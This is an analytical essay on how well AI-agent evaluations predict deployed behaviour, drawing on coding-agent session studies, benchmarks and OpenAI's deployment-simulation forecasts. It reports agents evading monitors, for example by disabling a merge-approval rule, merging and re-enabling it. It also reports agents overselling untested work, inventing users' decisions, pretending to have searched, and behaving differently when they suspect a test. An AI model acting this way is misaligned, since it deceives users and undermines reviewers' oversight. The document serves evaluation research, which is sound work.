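Whether a test makes a model look better or worse than it would in deployment probably depends on what the model thinks the examiner wants. An agent that finds a colleague's password in an office scenario may suspect a test of honesty and leave it alone. The same agent in a hacking competition may suspect that the password is there for it to use. Evaluators can get some idea of this by reading the reasoning in runs where the model suspects a test and reporting the two kinds of suspicion separately, though this misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down.

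Rajamanoharan and Nanda also warn against excusing a model because it thought it was solving a puzzle, since some real situations will look like puzzles too. Similarly, the LessWrong page's main argument is that if a model consistently does serious harm because it tends to form unreasonable beliefs, such as that real people are part of a simulation, this should count as an alignment failure even when the mistake is honest. Claude models have attacked real companies during security exercises, so the worry is not just hypothetical.

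For an agent already in deployment, a useful check is to search its records for runs in which it described a real user's files or a real website as simulated, and read what it did next.

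## What deployed agents are asked to do with the same tools

Even a model that never detects that it is being tested may behave differently in deployment, because people ask it for different things. Researchers can check the use premise, that a test's tasks and users resemble real ones, against records of real sessions. The fullest public records come from coding agents, so the premise is easier to check for them than for agents that handle invoices or book hotels.

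### What agents run in the shell

TraceLab is a collection of session records from Claude and Codex coding agents. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab*, report that bash made up 56.9% of the agents' tool calls and 56.6% of the time they spent on tools. They then split each command into the separate programs it ran:

| | Claude | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Bash calls analysed | 158,610 | 264,670 |
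| Calls that ran more than one program | 84.2% | 28.7% |
| Average number of programs per call | 5.62 | 1.53 |
| Git, as a share of programs run | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| Python, as a share of programs run | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Python, as a share of running time | over half | 35.7% |

Much of the work involved files. Claude used `grep`, `head` and `tail` more often, while Codex made more use of `sed`, which prints or edits selected lines, and `rg` (ripgrep). Python took so much of the time because some Python runs last several minutes, while programs such as `grep` finish quickly. The timings cover only calls that ran a single program, which excludes most of Claude's calls.

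These figures are good evidence that a real shell is the right tool to test. A test that refuses joined commands would block Claude's usual way of working but affect Codex much less. A test that stops every command after 30 seconds would cut off some of the Python runs that deployed agents wait for.

A list of commands doesn't show what the user wanted. An agent might run `grep -rn "timeout" src` to fix a bug, to explain to a new employee how the program handles slow connections, or to find out whether anything still depends on an old setting. In the last two cases, it shouldn't change any files. A test that only asks for bug fixes includes the same command but covers only one of these three tasks.

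### Requests, corrections and unfinished work

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Shell commands again made up more than 45% of tool calls. A language model sorted the users' prompts by purpose. The most common specific purpose was understanding existing code (18.2%), followed by git operations (12.6%), writing new code (12.1%) and debugging (12.1%). Nearly a third of prompts fitted none of the categories. SWE-bench's tasks most resemble debugging, which accounted for only about one in eight prompts, so its mix of tasks is very different from what these users asked for.

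Real requests also tend to contain less information. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant that a company used internally. Of the 13,530 sessions in which code changed, 53% opened with a clear description of the problem and no suggestion about its cause, such as "Exported dates are one day early." Only 19% opened with a clear description and a correct idea of the cause. Users were sometimes vague ("The export looks off") or wrong about the cause, and many changed style between messages.

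In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of turns, they pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, although one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. Benchmarks that leave an agent alone for hours on a long task therefore test a situation that occurs in deployment but was rare among these users.

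Deployed agents also inherit earlier work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat. After a session in which a user objected to something the agent did, the next session in the same project also drew an objection 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Some faults probably carry over because their cause stays in the project until somebody fixes it. However, the same pattern would appear if some projects were harder than others, or if some users complained more. An evaluator who starts every task in a fresh sandbox can't tell which explanation is right.

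Finally, users judge a deployed agent's work by deciding whether to keep it, whereas a benchmark usually runs tests that the agent can't see. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in users' *commits*, the saved changes that make up a project's history. The figure was 44% in the earlier release, so it depends heavily on which sessions the collection contains or how the researchers processed them. Discarded code isn't always bad, since users change their minds and agents rewrite their own drafts.

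*SWE-bench* scores provide a more direct comparison. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked project maintainers whether they would accept agents' pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes awaiting review. Maintainers are inconsistent, and they approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR therefore counted a 68% approval rate as 100%, and 34% as 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's.

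That gap is large and has nothing to do with whether the shell was real. But users won't necessarily throw away a quarter of an agent's work, because a maintainer can ask for changes and may accept the second version.

### How much freedom deployed agents have

Owners give coding agents more freedom than they give most other agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners across 26 fields, including finance and healthcare, between April and November 2025. Of 306 valid survey responses, 86 described a system in production or in a pilot with real users.

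Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agents took before a person intervened, 68% said at most 10 and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used a fixed workflow. One team's insurance agent, for example, always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox. Some agents could read data but not change it, and some customer-facing ones needed human approval at critical steps.

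A test that gives the same model a shell and 200 unsupervised steps would overstate the opportunities for misconduct in most of these products. It could also understate how well the products work, because their users can correct a mistake at step 8 before it ruins the rest of the job.

Fifteen of these 20 teams had no benchmark of test tasks with expected answers. They relied instead on user feedback, comparisons between live versions and monitoring. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the outputs, 52% used a judge model and 42% used fixed rules, with many combining methods.

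The samples are so small that, even if they were random samples of deployed agents, the 68% would be compatible with a true figure from about 56% to 79%, and the 74% with one from about 57% to 86%. They weren't random, because Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks. The survey is also a year old, and coding agents in 2026 run for longer. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) examined 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026 and counted 761 million calls to language models, or about 59 per session. Users sent few messages, and each one started a long loop of model calls and tool use. Ten steps is a long run for some deployed agents and a short one for others, so an evaluator needs to know which product a test is meant to represent.

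### What changes when a user replies

Several of these differences have measurable effects. Wu and colleagues gave 11 agents 72 code-repair tasks in which a simulated user responded after every turn. The simulated user's manner changed during the conversation in patterns taken from the real sessions. These are the percentages of tasks that the four leading agents had solved after a given number of turns (a turn in which the agent changed no code counted as half):

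| Agent | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1 | 58.3 | 76.4 | 80.6 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5 | 55.6 | 77.8 | 81.9 |

Fable ranked first of the four after one turn and last after eight, while Astra moved from last to first. Each of the 72 tasks is worth 1.4 percentage points. Fable led Astra by 14 tasks after one turn and trailed it by four at the end. The loss of Fable's lead is convincing, but the final order could easily be chance. Fable also refused some tasks, which counted as failures.

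The rise from the first column to the last doesn't measure how much a real user would help. Twenty-two of the tasks contained a second problem that the agent needed further turns to reach. The simulated user also used hidden test results to choose its complaints, so it could point out faults that a real user might not notice for weeks.

Wu and colleagues then isolated the effect of the user's manner. Four agents repeated the 50 single-problem tasks with a user who was always clear and always right about the cause. The score rewards solving a task early:

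```
score = (5 + 1 − turns used) / 5     if solved within 5 turns
score = 0                            otherwise
```

An agent that needs three turns scores 0.6. Replacing the ideal user with the more realistic one lowered the average score from 0.656 to 0.580 for Astra, from 0.628 to 0.562 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 0.688 to 0.668 for Opus 5, but raised it from 0.428 to 0.470 for Kimi K3. The average number of turns changed by less than 0.5 for all four.

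Vague or mistaken requests did fairly little damage in this experiment, probably because the user stayed in the conversation and could clear up misunderstandings. An agent that gets one vague request and no further help would probably do worse, so a test with realistic prompts should also include the user who normally follows them up.

### Everyday tasks in untidy folders

*ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026), released in November 2026, tries to represent ordinary users more directly. Its 100 everyday tasks are based on more than 10 million user requests, and each is set in a workspace with messy files and conflicting sources. The evaluation covered 12 models, five harnesses and three levels of reasoning effort, totalling 53,100 runs. A run passed only if the result was correct and the agent broke no safety rule.

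The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of the time. The harnesses' averages ranged from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for OpenClaw, consistent with the small harness effects in the larger code-repair experiments. The OpenClaw Foundation published the benchmark, so its own harness's first place warrants some caution, but a 2.3-point spread is little reason to choose one harness over another.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that the agent left out information in 51% of the failures to complete a task, and that in 87% of those cases it had already collected the information. So in about 44% of failures, the agent had found what the user needed but didn't pass it on. An evaluator who only checked whether the agent could search files and read spreadsheets would have missed these failures.

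Repeated runs also gave different results. Rubio-Licht gives two further figures for Astra, 75% and 49%, the second after two more repetitions. These figures make sense if Astra solved 75% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 49% in all three. If so, it solved about a quarter of the tasks on some attempts but not others.

ShellBench can't show that realistic conditions cut agents' scores to 60%, because nobody has run the same tasks with tidy files and complete instructions. Its tasks may be harder than those in other benchmarks, and they may not be a representative sample of requests. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, writes that they are based on patterns in real, anonymised interactions, but he told Rubio-Licht that the designers wanted tasks that "gave us good signals on how the models were performing". A task that every model passes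 gives no such signal, even if people often ask for it.

The safety results are more informative. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) gives the number of safety failures among runs with a correct result, and Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) gives the rate for all runs. Subtraction gives the rest, provided that both articles counted failures in the same way:

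| | Runs | Safety failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 26,151 | 2,589 | 9.9% |
| Incorrect result | 26,949 | about 5,750 | about 21% |
| All runs | 53,100 | about 8,340 | 15.7% |

An evaluator who looked only at the finished work would have approved 2,589 runs in which the agent broke a safety rule. Unsafe behaviour was about twice as common when the agent failed the task, although weaker models may account for much of that difference.

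### Misconduct in real coding sessions

ShellBench's evaluators still wrote the tasks and the safety rules. In August 2026 the research lab Transluce searched 8,600 transcripts, from SWE-chat and its own staff's coding sessions, for two kinds of misconduct that nobody had set up. *Monitor evasion* means weakening or bypassing a check on the agent's work without the user's permission. *Overselling* means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports, such as reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them.

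Baumann and colleagues report that Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. A case counted as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences.

The researchers built a judge for each behaviour in stages:

1. They gave Claude Fable a plain description of the behaviour, sample rubrics for other behaviours and annotated transcripts. Fable drafted a detailed rubric, which they reviewed and partly rewrote.
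2. They applied the rubric to 100 random sessions, read a selection of the cases marked severe, compared the results with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts, and revised the rubric.
3. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write the best case for innocence in every session marked severe and then decide whether to overturn the verdict. They read the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

Claude Opus 5 then judged the sessions. The second and third stages mainly guarded against false accusations, so a severe case is fairly likely to be genuine, but they did less to catch missed cases. The researchers found omissions particularly hard to detect, because a judge has to read the whole transcript to confirm that an agent never did something it had promised.

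The 1.9% also depends on whose sessions were collected. A single user's sessions contained almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user had written detailed review rules that agents could break. Without that user, the rate would probably be closer to 1%. But many sessions had no review or check for an agent to evade. If only a quarter of all sessions had one, for example, the rate among those would be 7.6%. The average may therefore understate the rate for a company with strict review rules.

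The study also cannot rank models, because developers chose which model to use for each job, and a model given difficult work could look worse than one given easy work. AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat*, a page about the same data, notes that only one system answered each prompt, so there is no record of what another would have done. A fair comparison would require replaying the same sessions with different models.

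Even the average may not apply to other developers. SWE-chat covers people who work on public projects and agree to share their logs, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes frequent misbehaviour on difficult, hard-to-check tasks that agents did alone, and predicts much less of it when a developer works closely with an agent on ordinary software. If that is right, rates of misbehaviour will rise as people delegate harder work, even if the models stay the same.

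### Smaller failures that users noticed

Tang and colleagues used a lower threshold, counting any episode in which the user's messages showed that the agent had departed from what the user asked for or meant. A model extracted the episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half of them for lack of evidence. Human reviewers checked a sample of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them to be genuine.

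Of the 16,118 remaining episodes, 38% involved breaking an explicit instruction, 27% misreading what the user wanted, 23% misreporting the agent's own work and 18% faulty code. An episode could belong to more than one category. There were about 18 episodes of misreporting per 100 sessions, ten times Transluce's rate of severe overselling. The two figures are compatible because Transluce counted only severe cases, including any that the user never noticed, while Tang and colleagues also counted minor ones, but only if the user objected.

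Most of the episodes wasted the user's time and reduced their trust but did no lasting damage. In 11 episodes (0.07%), the agent did damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work that the user hadn't saved to the project's history. This figure is low partly because users were watching. In 91% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself only after the user pushed back. The same agent might do more harm if it worked overnight with nobody watching.

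Violations of instructions accounted for 49% of the episodes with terminal agents and 32% of those with agents built into a code editor, while faulty code accounted for 8% and 23%. When terminal agents caused damage, they were more likely than editor agents to damage something outside the code, such as a live website. The two groups used different agents for different work, so the terminal itself may not be the cause. Still, a test that only checks whether the code runs would miss the most common complaint about terminal agents.

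Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per user message fell, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking instructions or making false reports. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more reliably than it rewards following instructions and reporting honestly. Benchmarks that grade only the code have the same bias.

### What a fixed prompt could have shown

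Many of these failures don't need further input from a user. In one session from the Transluce study, an agent proposed merging its changes into a project's main version, which required another person's approval. It turned off the requirement, merged the changes and turned the requirement back on. The user sent no message between the proposal and the merge. An evaluator could reproduce this with one prompt, a protected project and an account with permission to change the approval rule.

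Other failures need more than that:

| What happened in real sessions | What a test would need |
|---|---|
| The agent switched off a review rule to merge its work | A rule, and the power to remove it |
| The agent claimed a success that it hadn't checked | A grader that compares the final message with the log |
| The agent's question tool returned 16 empty answers, and it invented the user's decisions | A question tool that fails |
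| The agent broke an instruction again after the user objected | A user who replies |
| A fault returned in the next session | Files and history from an earlier session |

The first three would work with a fixed prompt and no user. The third might happen by accident if a harness returns an empty answer when the agent asks a question and there is no user to respond. Evaluators could therefore find more misconduct with many benchmarks if they added real checks for the agent to evade and graded its report as well as its code. How often such failures occur in deployment would still depend on how many projects have review rules and how many agents can remove them.

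Misread requests are harder to test. When a user asks for "pagination" and the agent builds a page that scrolls forever, the request alone isn't enough to determine who is right. The evaluator has to decide in advance what the imaginary user meant. After spelling that out for the grader, the evaluator may be tempted to make the prompt just as clear, which would remove the ambiguity being tested.

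A user's reaction can also determine whether something was misconduct. In one session, an agent repeatedly overrode a project's merge rules, and the user then asked it to commit more changes. The user may have been happy to skip the rules, or may not have noticed the overrides. A fixed prompt can settle this by stating that the agent must not bypass review, but real users often don't say whether it may.

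Evaluators don't always need a full simulated user to test for failures that appear only after a user replies. They can follow any coding task with the same question, "Did you run the tests, and did they all pass?" The question makes sense whatever the agent has done, and evaluators can check the answer against the log. An agent that has oversold its work can then either admit it or repeat the claim.

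## Forecasting deployed behaviour and checking the forecast

A developer can also test the conclusion of the five-premise argument directly, by predicting how often a new model will misbehave after release and then counting how often it does. OpenAI has done this for several of its models with a method called *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (July 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts with what happened.

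### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Write and freeze grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and have a judge model apply them. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
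5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Suppose someone asked the old model for train fares, got a table, and then asked whether these were today's prices. The new model receives that exchange and writes its own answer. If it writes that it has just checked the prices without having looked them up, the judge flags the reply.

The method largely satisfies the use premise because it uses real requests in their usual proportions. However, the simulation stops after one reply, so it doesn't include the user's reaction. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

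The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, then improved their software and froze a second set after the release but before they had seen the outcomes. The main results use the second set, with two later corrections to the baselines.

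### How good the forecasts were

The easiest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the frequency of a category of misbehaviour covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

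Half of Challenging Prompts' six errors concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the test set predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for Challenging Prompts, which is much less impressive. But the errors also show a weakness of such test sets, because a test that every model passes can't detect that extremist content became more than five times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

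Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome, while using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast, with no simulation, gives about 0.87.

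The researchers' own comparison with that baseline was also disappointing. They scored each forecast by how surprising the actual count would have been if the forecast were right. Deployment simulation did better than last time's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but it had no advantage on average. These four categories show how uneven the forecasts were (rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
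|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row succeeded, coming within 5% of the actual rate even though lying about tools more than tripled. In the last two rows, the forecast was wrong about the direction of change. *Calculator hacking* means that a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low, and an evaluator who relied on that forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

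Deployment simulation is most useful when the rate of a behaviour changes. Its forecasts were closer to the deployment rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers don't know before release which categories will change, so they can't choose to rely on only those forecasts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is about 15 or 7 in 100,000. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a rare one, but not to show whether a modest safety fix has worked.

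### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. The researchers separated these causes for GPT-5.4 by running one more simulation, which started from GPT-5.4's own conversations after its release:

```
A = simulated rate, starting from conversations with GPT-5.2
B = simulated rate, starting from conversations with GPT-5.4
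C = actual rate for GPT-5.4

forecast / actual = A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)
```

A and B come from the same model and the same simulation, so A/B measures the effect of the conversations. B and C come from the same model and similar conversations, so B/C measures the effect of the simulated environment. The two effects can cancel out. If the older conversations double the estimate and the simulated environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

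Flaws in the environment were the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from that used to serve real users, a problem they have since fixed.

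Of the five premises, B/C covers the action, environment and harness, while A/B covers part of use. So for ChatGPT, a mismatch in the surrounding software reduced the forecast's accuracy more than several months of change in what people asked. This is encouraging, because developers can control their software but not their users. But the result covers only successive versions of one product. If a new model can operate a user's bank account, people will make requests that no earlier conversation contains.

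In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than it did between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but the pattern suggests that a forecaster should start from the most recent conversations available.

Replaying conversations can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their automated search of simulated replies would have caught it before release. This is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common, so it is weak evidence of how often the search would miss something.

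### Benchmarks that look like benchmarks

In the same experiments, the researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own runs and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. OpenAI reports that the model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs as evaluations for each group of benchmarks, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

SWE-bench was among the benchmarks, so giving an agent real code and working tools doesn't stop it from recognising a test. In its reasoning, the model mostly cited the format of the task, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. An evaluator could remove clues like these without changing the tools.

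The comparison is a little unfair to coding benchmarks because the real conversations all came from ChatGPT and none from Codex. GPT-5.2 might also have mistaken many real coding sessions for tests, which would make the gap for coding work smaller than 5% against 99%.

In the alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned, unprompted, that its alignment was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers found no such reasoning in the capability benchmarks, even though the model could identify nearly every run as a test when asked directly. Its high detection rate is therefore a poor reason to discard SWE-bench scores, but it does give more cause to worry about tests of conduct.

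### Replaying a coding agent's session

None of the 60 rate forecasts concerned shell work. The sample excluded Codex, business accounts and conversations with file attachments, so the 0.91 correlation and the typical error of 1.5 do not show how well anyone can forecast a coding agent's behaviour.

Replaying an agent's session is much harder than replaying a chat. A session may contain hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on the state of files and services at the time. Evaluators can't simply let the new model act on live systems, because it might do the damage they want to predict.

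The researchers therefore had a second language model write the tool results. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, and gave this simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any outage that occurred at the time
- the project's code as it stood at that moment, in a container where the simulator could run commands
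- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

Suppose the new model searches the code for "timeout", pushes a change to the team's server and then queries another service for the build result. The simulator can run the search in the container and return its real output. For the push, it can look up how the server normally responds and write something similar. But nobody ever built this version of the code, so the simulator can't look up the build result even with read-only access and has to invent a plausible one. One run can therefore mix real command output with invented results.

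The researchers measured the simulator's realism win rate by having GPT-5.4 choose between a real and a simulated ending to the same session. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four. The latter is far above most win rates for audits that an auditor model invents from scratch. Each aid seemed to help on its own, so an evaluator who can supply only the code and a container should still benefit.

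Newer judges have been slightly better at telling simulated endings from real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated ending as the real one 42% of the time when it had produced the simulation itself, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the release.

However, a simulation can look real and still give the wrong rates. The researchers checked the rates by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own Codex sessions, and the results fell just about within the margin of error of the real ones. This check tests the simulated environment but not the forecast, since the conversations and the model were the same.

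OpenAI made a better check with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its simulation suggested that the model would take actions that were seriously unwanted, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then monitored real use inside the company and found increases "of similar magnitude". This is the most direct evidence that a forecast of a shell agent's conduct can come true, but it isn't strong evidence. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the increases in the text, and some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast wasn't based only on the old model's traffic.

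The same system card also reports that OpenAI could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT with the real rates, because it had changed its simulation too much after publishing them. A developer who wants to check a forecast has to keep the old measuring software running until the real rates are known.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both completed 54,218 Codex tasks from the same starting points in the real Codex harness. The monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%), a fall of 53%. If the flags are independent, the data are compatible with a fall of about 30% to 70%, so Astra's improvement in the simulation is very unlikely to be due to chance.

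Astra also mentioned a possible test more often, in 9.6% of runs compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra may therefore have behaved better because it recognised the simulation. OpenAI looked at the tasks where neither model had voiced suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, Astra could still have suspected a test without saying so. It would help to know how often Astra mentions a possible test in its own real sessions. If that figure is also near 10%, the suspicion comes from the model and not from a fault in the simulation.

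### Checking simulated passes against real devices

OpenAI judges its tool simulator partly by whether another model finds the results believable. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, used a camera instead. They took actions that a smart-home simulator had marked as successful, repeated them with real lights in a real home, and checked what happened. In 240 trials that the simulator had passed, they applied four standards of success:

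| Standard of success | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| The system had reported the command as complete | 240 |
| The home's software reported the right state | 20 |
| The camera showed the light in the right state | 42 |
| The light settled in the right state | 0 |

All four rows describe the same trials. The lights always ended up in the correct state, but when an agent checked a fraction of a second after sending "turn off", the light was sometimes still on, whereas in the simulator the change already counted as done. Zhan and colleagues deliberately included very early checks, down to 0.05 seconds after the command, so the 42 failures (17.5%) don't show how often smart homes go wrong.

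Shell commands have the same property as these lights. A command that restarts a web server can return before the server is ready to answer. An agent that requests a page immediately after the restart might get an error, wrongly conclude that its change broke the site, and undo it. A mock server that restarts instantly would never expose this mistake, while an agent that waits and tries again would do equally well on the mock and real servers.

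Zhan and colleagues also tried a second simulator to see whether passing in two simulators was better evidence than passing in one. The two gave the same result on every trial where both could produce one. However, both simplified time in the same way, so their agreement added no evidence, and only the physical test revealed the failures. An evaluator who runs a task against two mock mail servers could likewise mistake two passes for stronger evidence if neither mock ever delivers a message late.

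The failures were also specific to the installation. Zhan and colleagues ran 200 trials at two other sites and found no failures, partly because the software there reported a change only after the device had confirmed it. However, the cameras at those sites couldn't time events precisely enough to rule out brief visible failures.

In the original home, the failures were fairly predictable. Zhan and colleagues used data from some devices and actions to learn which simulated passes tended to fail, then forecast the failures when a door sensor switched a lamp. Their forecasts beat a simpler baseline in all 11 test sessions. But in seven of the last eight sessions, when the lighting conditions were controlled, a table of each device's past delays did better than their forecasts. OpenAI's forecasts also had trouble beating the previous rates. When conditions are stable, past results are hard to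 beat as a forecast, so an evaluator who has them should use them as the baseline.

### An experiment that changes one premise at a time

When a forecast fails, a developer wants to know which premise was wrong. OpenAI's split between environment and conversations partly helps, but it groups the action, environment and harness together. An evaluator could separate them by starting from real coding sessions and changing one premise at a time.

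The baseline group of runs would copy deployment as closely as is safe. It would use the deployed model, harness and tools, the beginning of a real session, and the project's files as they were at that moment, in a container without live network access. Outside services would need mocks or read-only connections. Each of the other groups would change one thing:

| Premise | Change from the baseline |
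|---|---|
| Action | Typed tools that run the same commands replace the shell |
| Environment | A language model writes every tool result |
| Harness | The evaluator's usual test harness replaces the deployed one, with the same tools |
| Recognition | A note tells the model that the session is a test |
| Use | Benchmark tasks replace the real requests |

If the agent oversteps its instructions in 2% of baseline runs and 1% of runs in the test harness, testing in that harness underestimates the baseline rate by half. If the rate stays at 2% with typed tools, the evaluator can use them with more confidence.

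For the recognition group, the note may make no difference to a model that already suspects a test, so the evaluator should also count how often the model voices suspicion in the baseline runs and compare that with how often it does so in real sessions.

Developers have the logs for this experiment, and most outsiders don't. OpenAI tried its chat method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. About 64% of the time, the public data correctly showed which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI calls WildChat "a loose but useful proxy". For coding agents, the public sessions in SWE-chat could serve the same purpose, because many of the projects' past versions are public too. An evaluator would still lack any files that the programmer never saved to the project's history,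 and would have to check how well such forecasts work.

The last step is to freeze the judge's instructions and the baseline rate before release, then apply the same judge to a random sample of real sessions. Any remaining gap between the baseline and real use is due to something the copy left out, a change in what people ask for, or chance.

### How many sessions it takes

The main obstacle is the number of runs. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is

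```
sessions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 2% and 1%, the formula gives

```
7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300
```

The number depends heavily on how rare the behaviour is:

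| Rates to tell apart | Example | Sessions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | Completing an ordinary task | about 350 |
| 20% and 10% | Cheating on impossible tasks | about 200 |
| 2% and 1% | Overstepping instructions | about 2,300 |
| 0.135% and 0.063% | Serious flags for Sol and Astra | about 30,000 |

A difference in capability takes far fewer tasks to detect than a difference in uncommon misconduct. Many studies with 100 or 200 tasks were too small to detect a doubling of a 1% failure rate, however realistic their tools were.

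The full experiment has six groups, or about 13,800 sessions. Running the model would cost about $7,700 at the $0.56 per task that Bechard and colleagues paid for their terminal agent. Their tasks were short, so long coding sessions could easily cost ten times as much. Because the experiment compares five groups against the same baseline, a careful evaluator would also use a stricter significance threshold for each comparison, which raises the number of sessions needed to about 3,400 per group.

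Errors by the judge also increase the number of sessions needed. Suppose the judge catches all real misconduct but wrongly flags 1% of innocent sessions. The measured rates rise to about 3% and 2%, and telling them apart takes about 3,900 sessions per group. Having people check every flagged session would remove most of those errors. At these rates, they would read around 70 transcripts in a group of 2,300.

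Using the same starting points in each group can reduce the number of sessions needed, because an agent is far more likely to misbehave from some starting points than from others. About 780 matched pairs are enough in the best case, where the agent misbehaves at 2% of the starting points in one group and at half of those same points in the other, and nowhere else. If misbehaviour in one group is unrelated to misbehaviour in the other, matching doesn't reduce the number. The use group can't be matched this way because its tasks are different.

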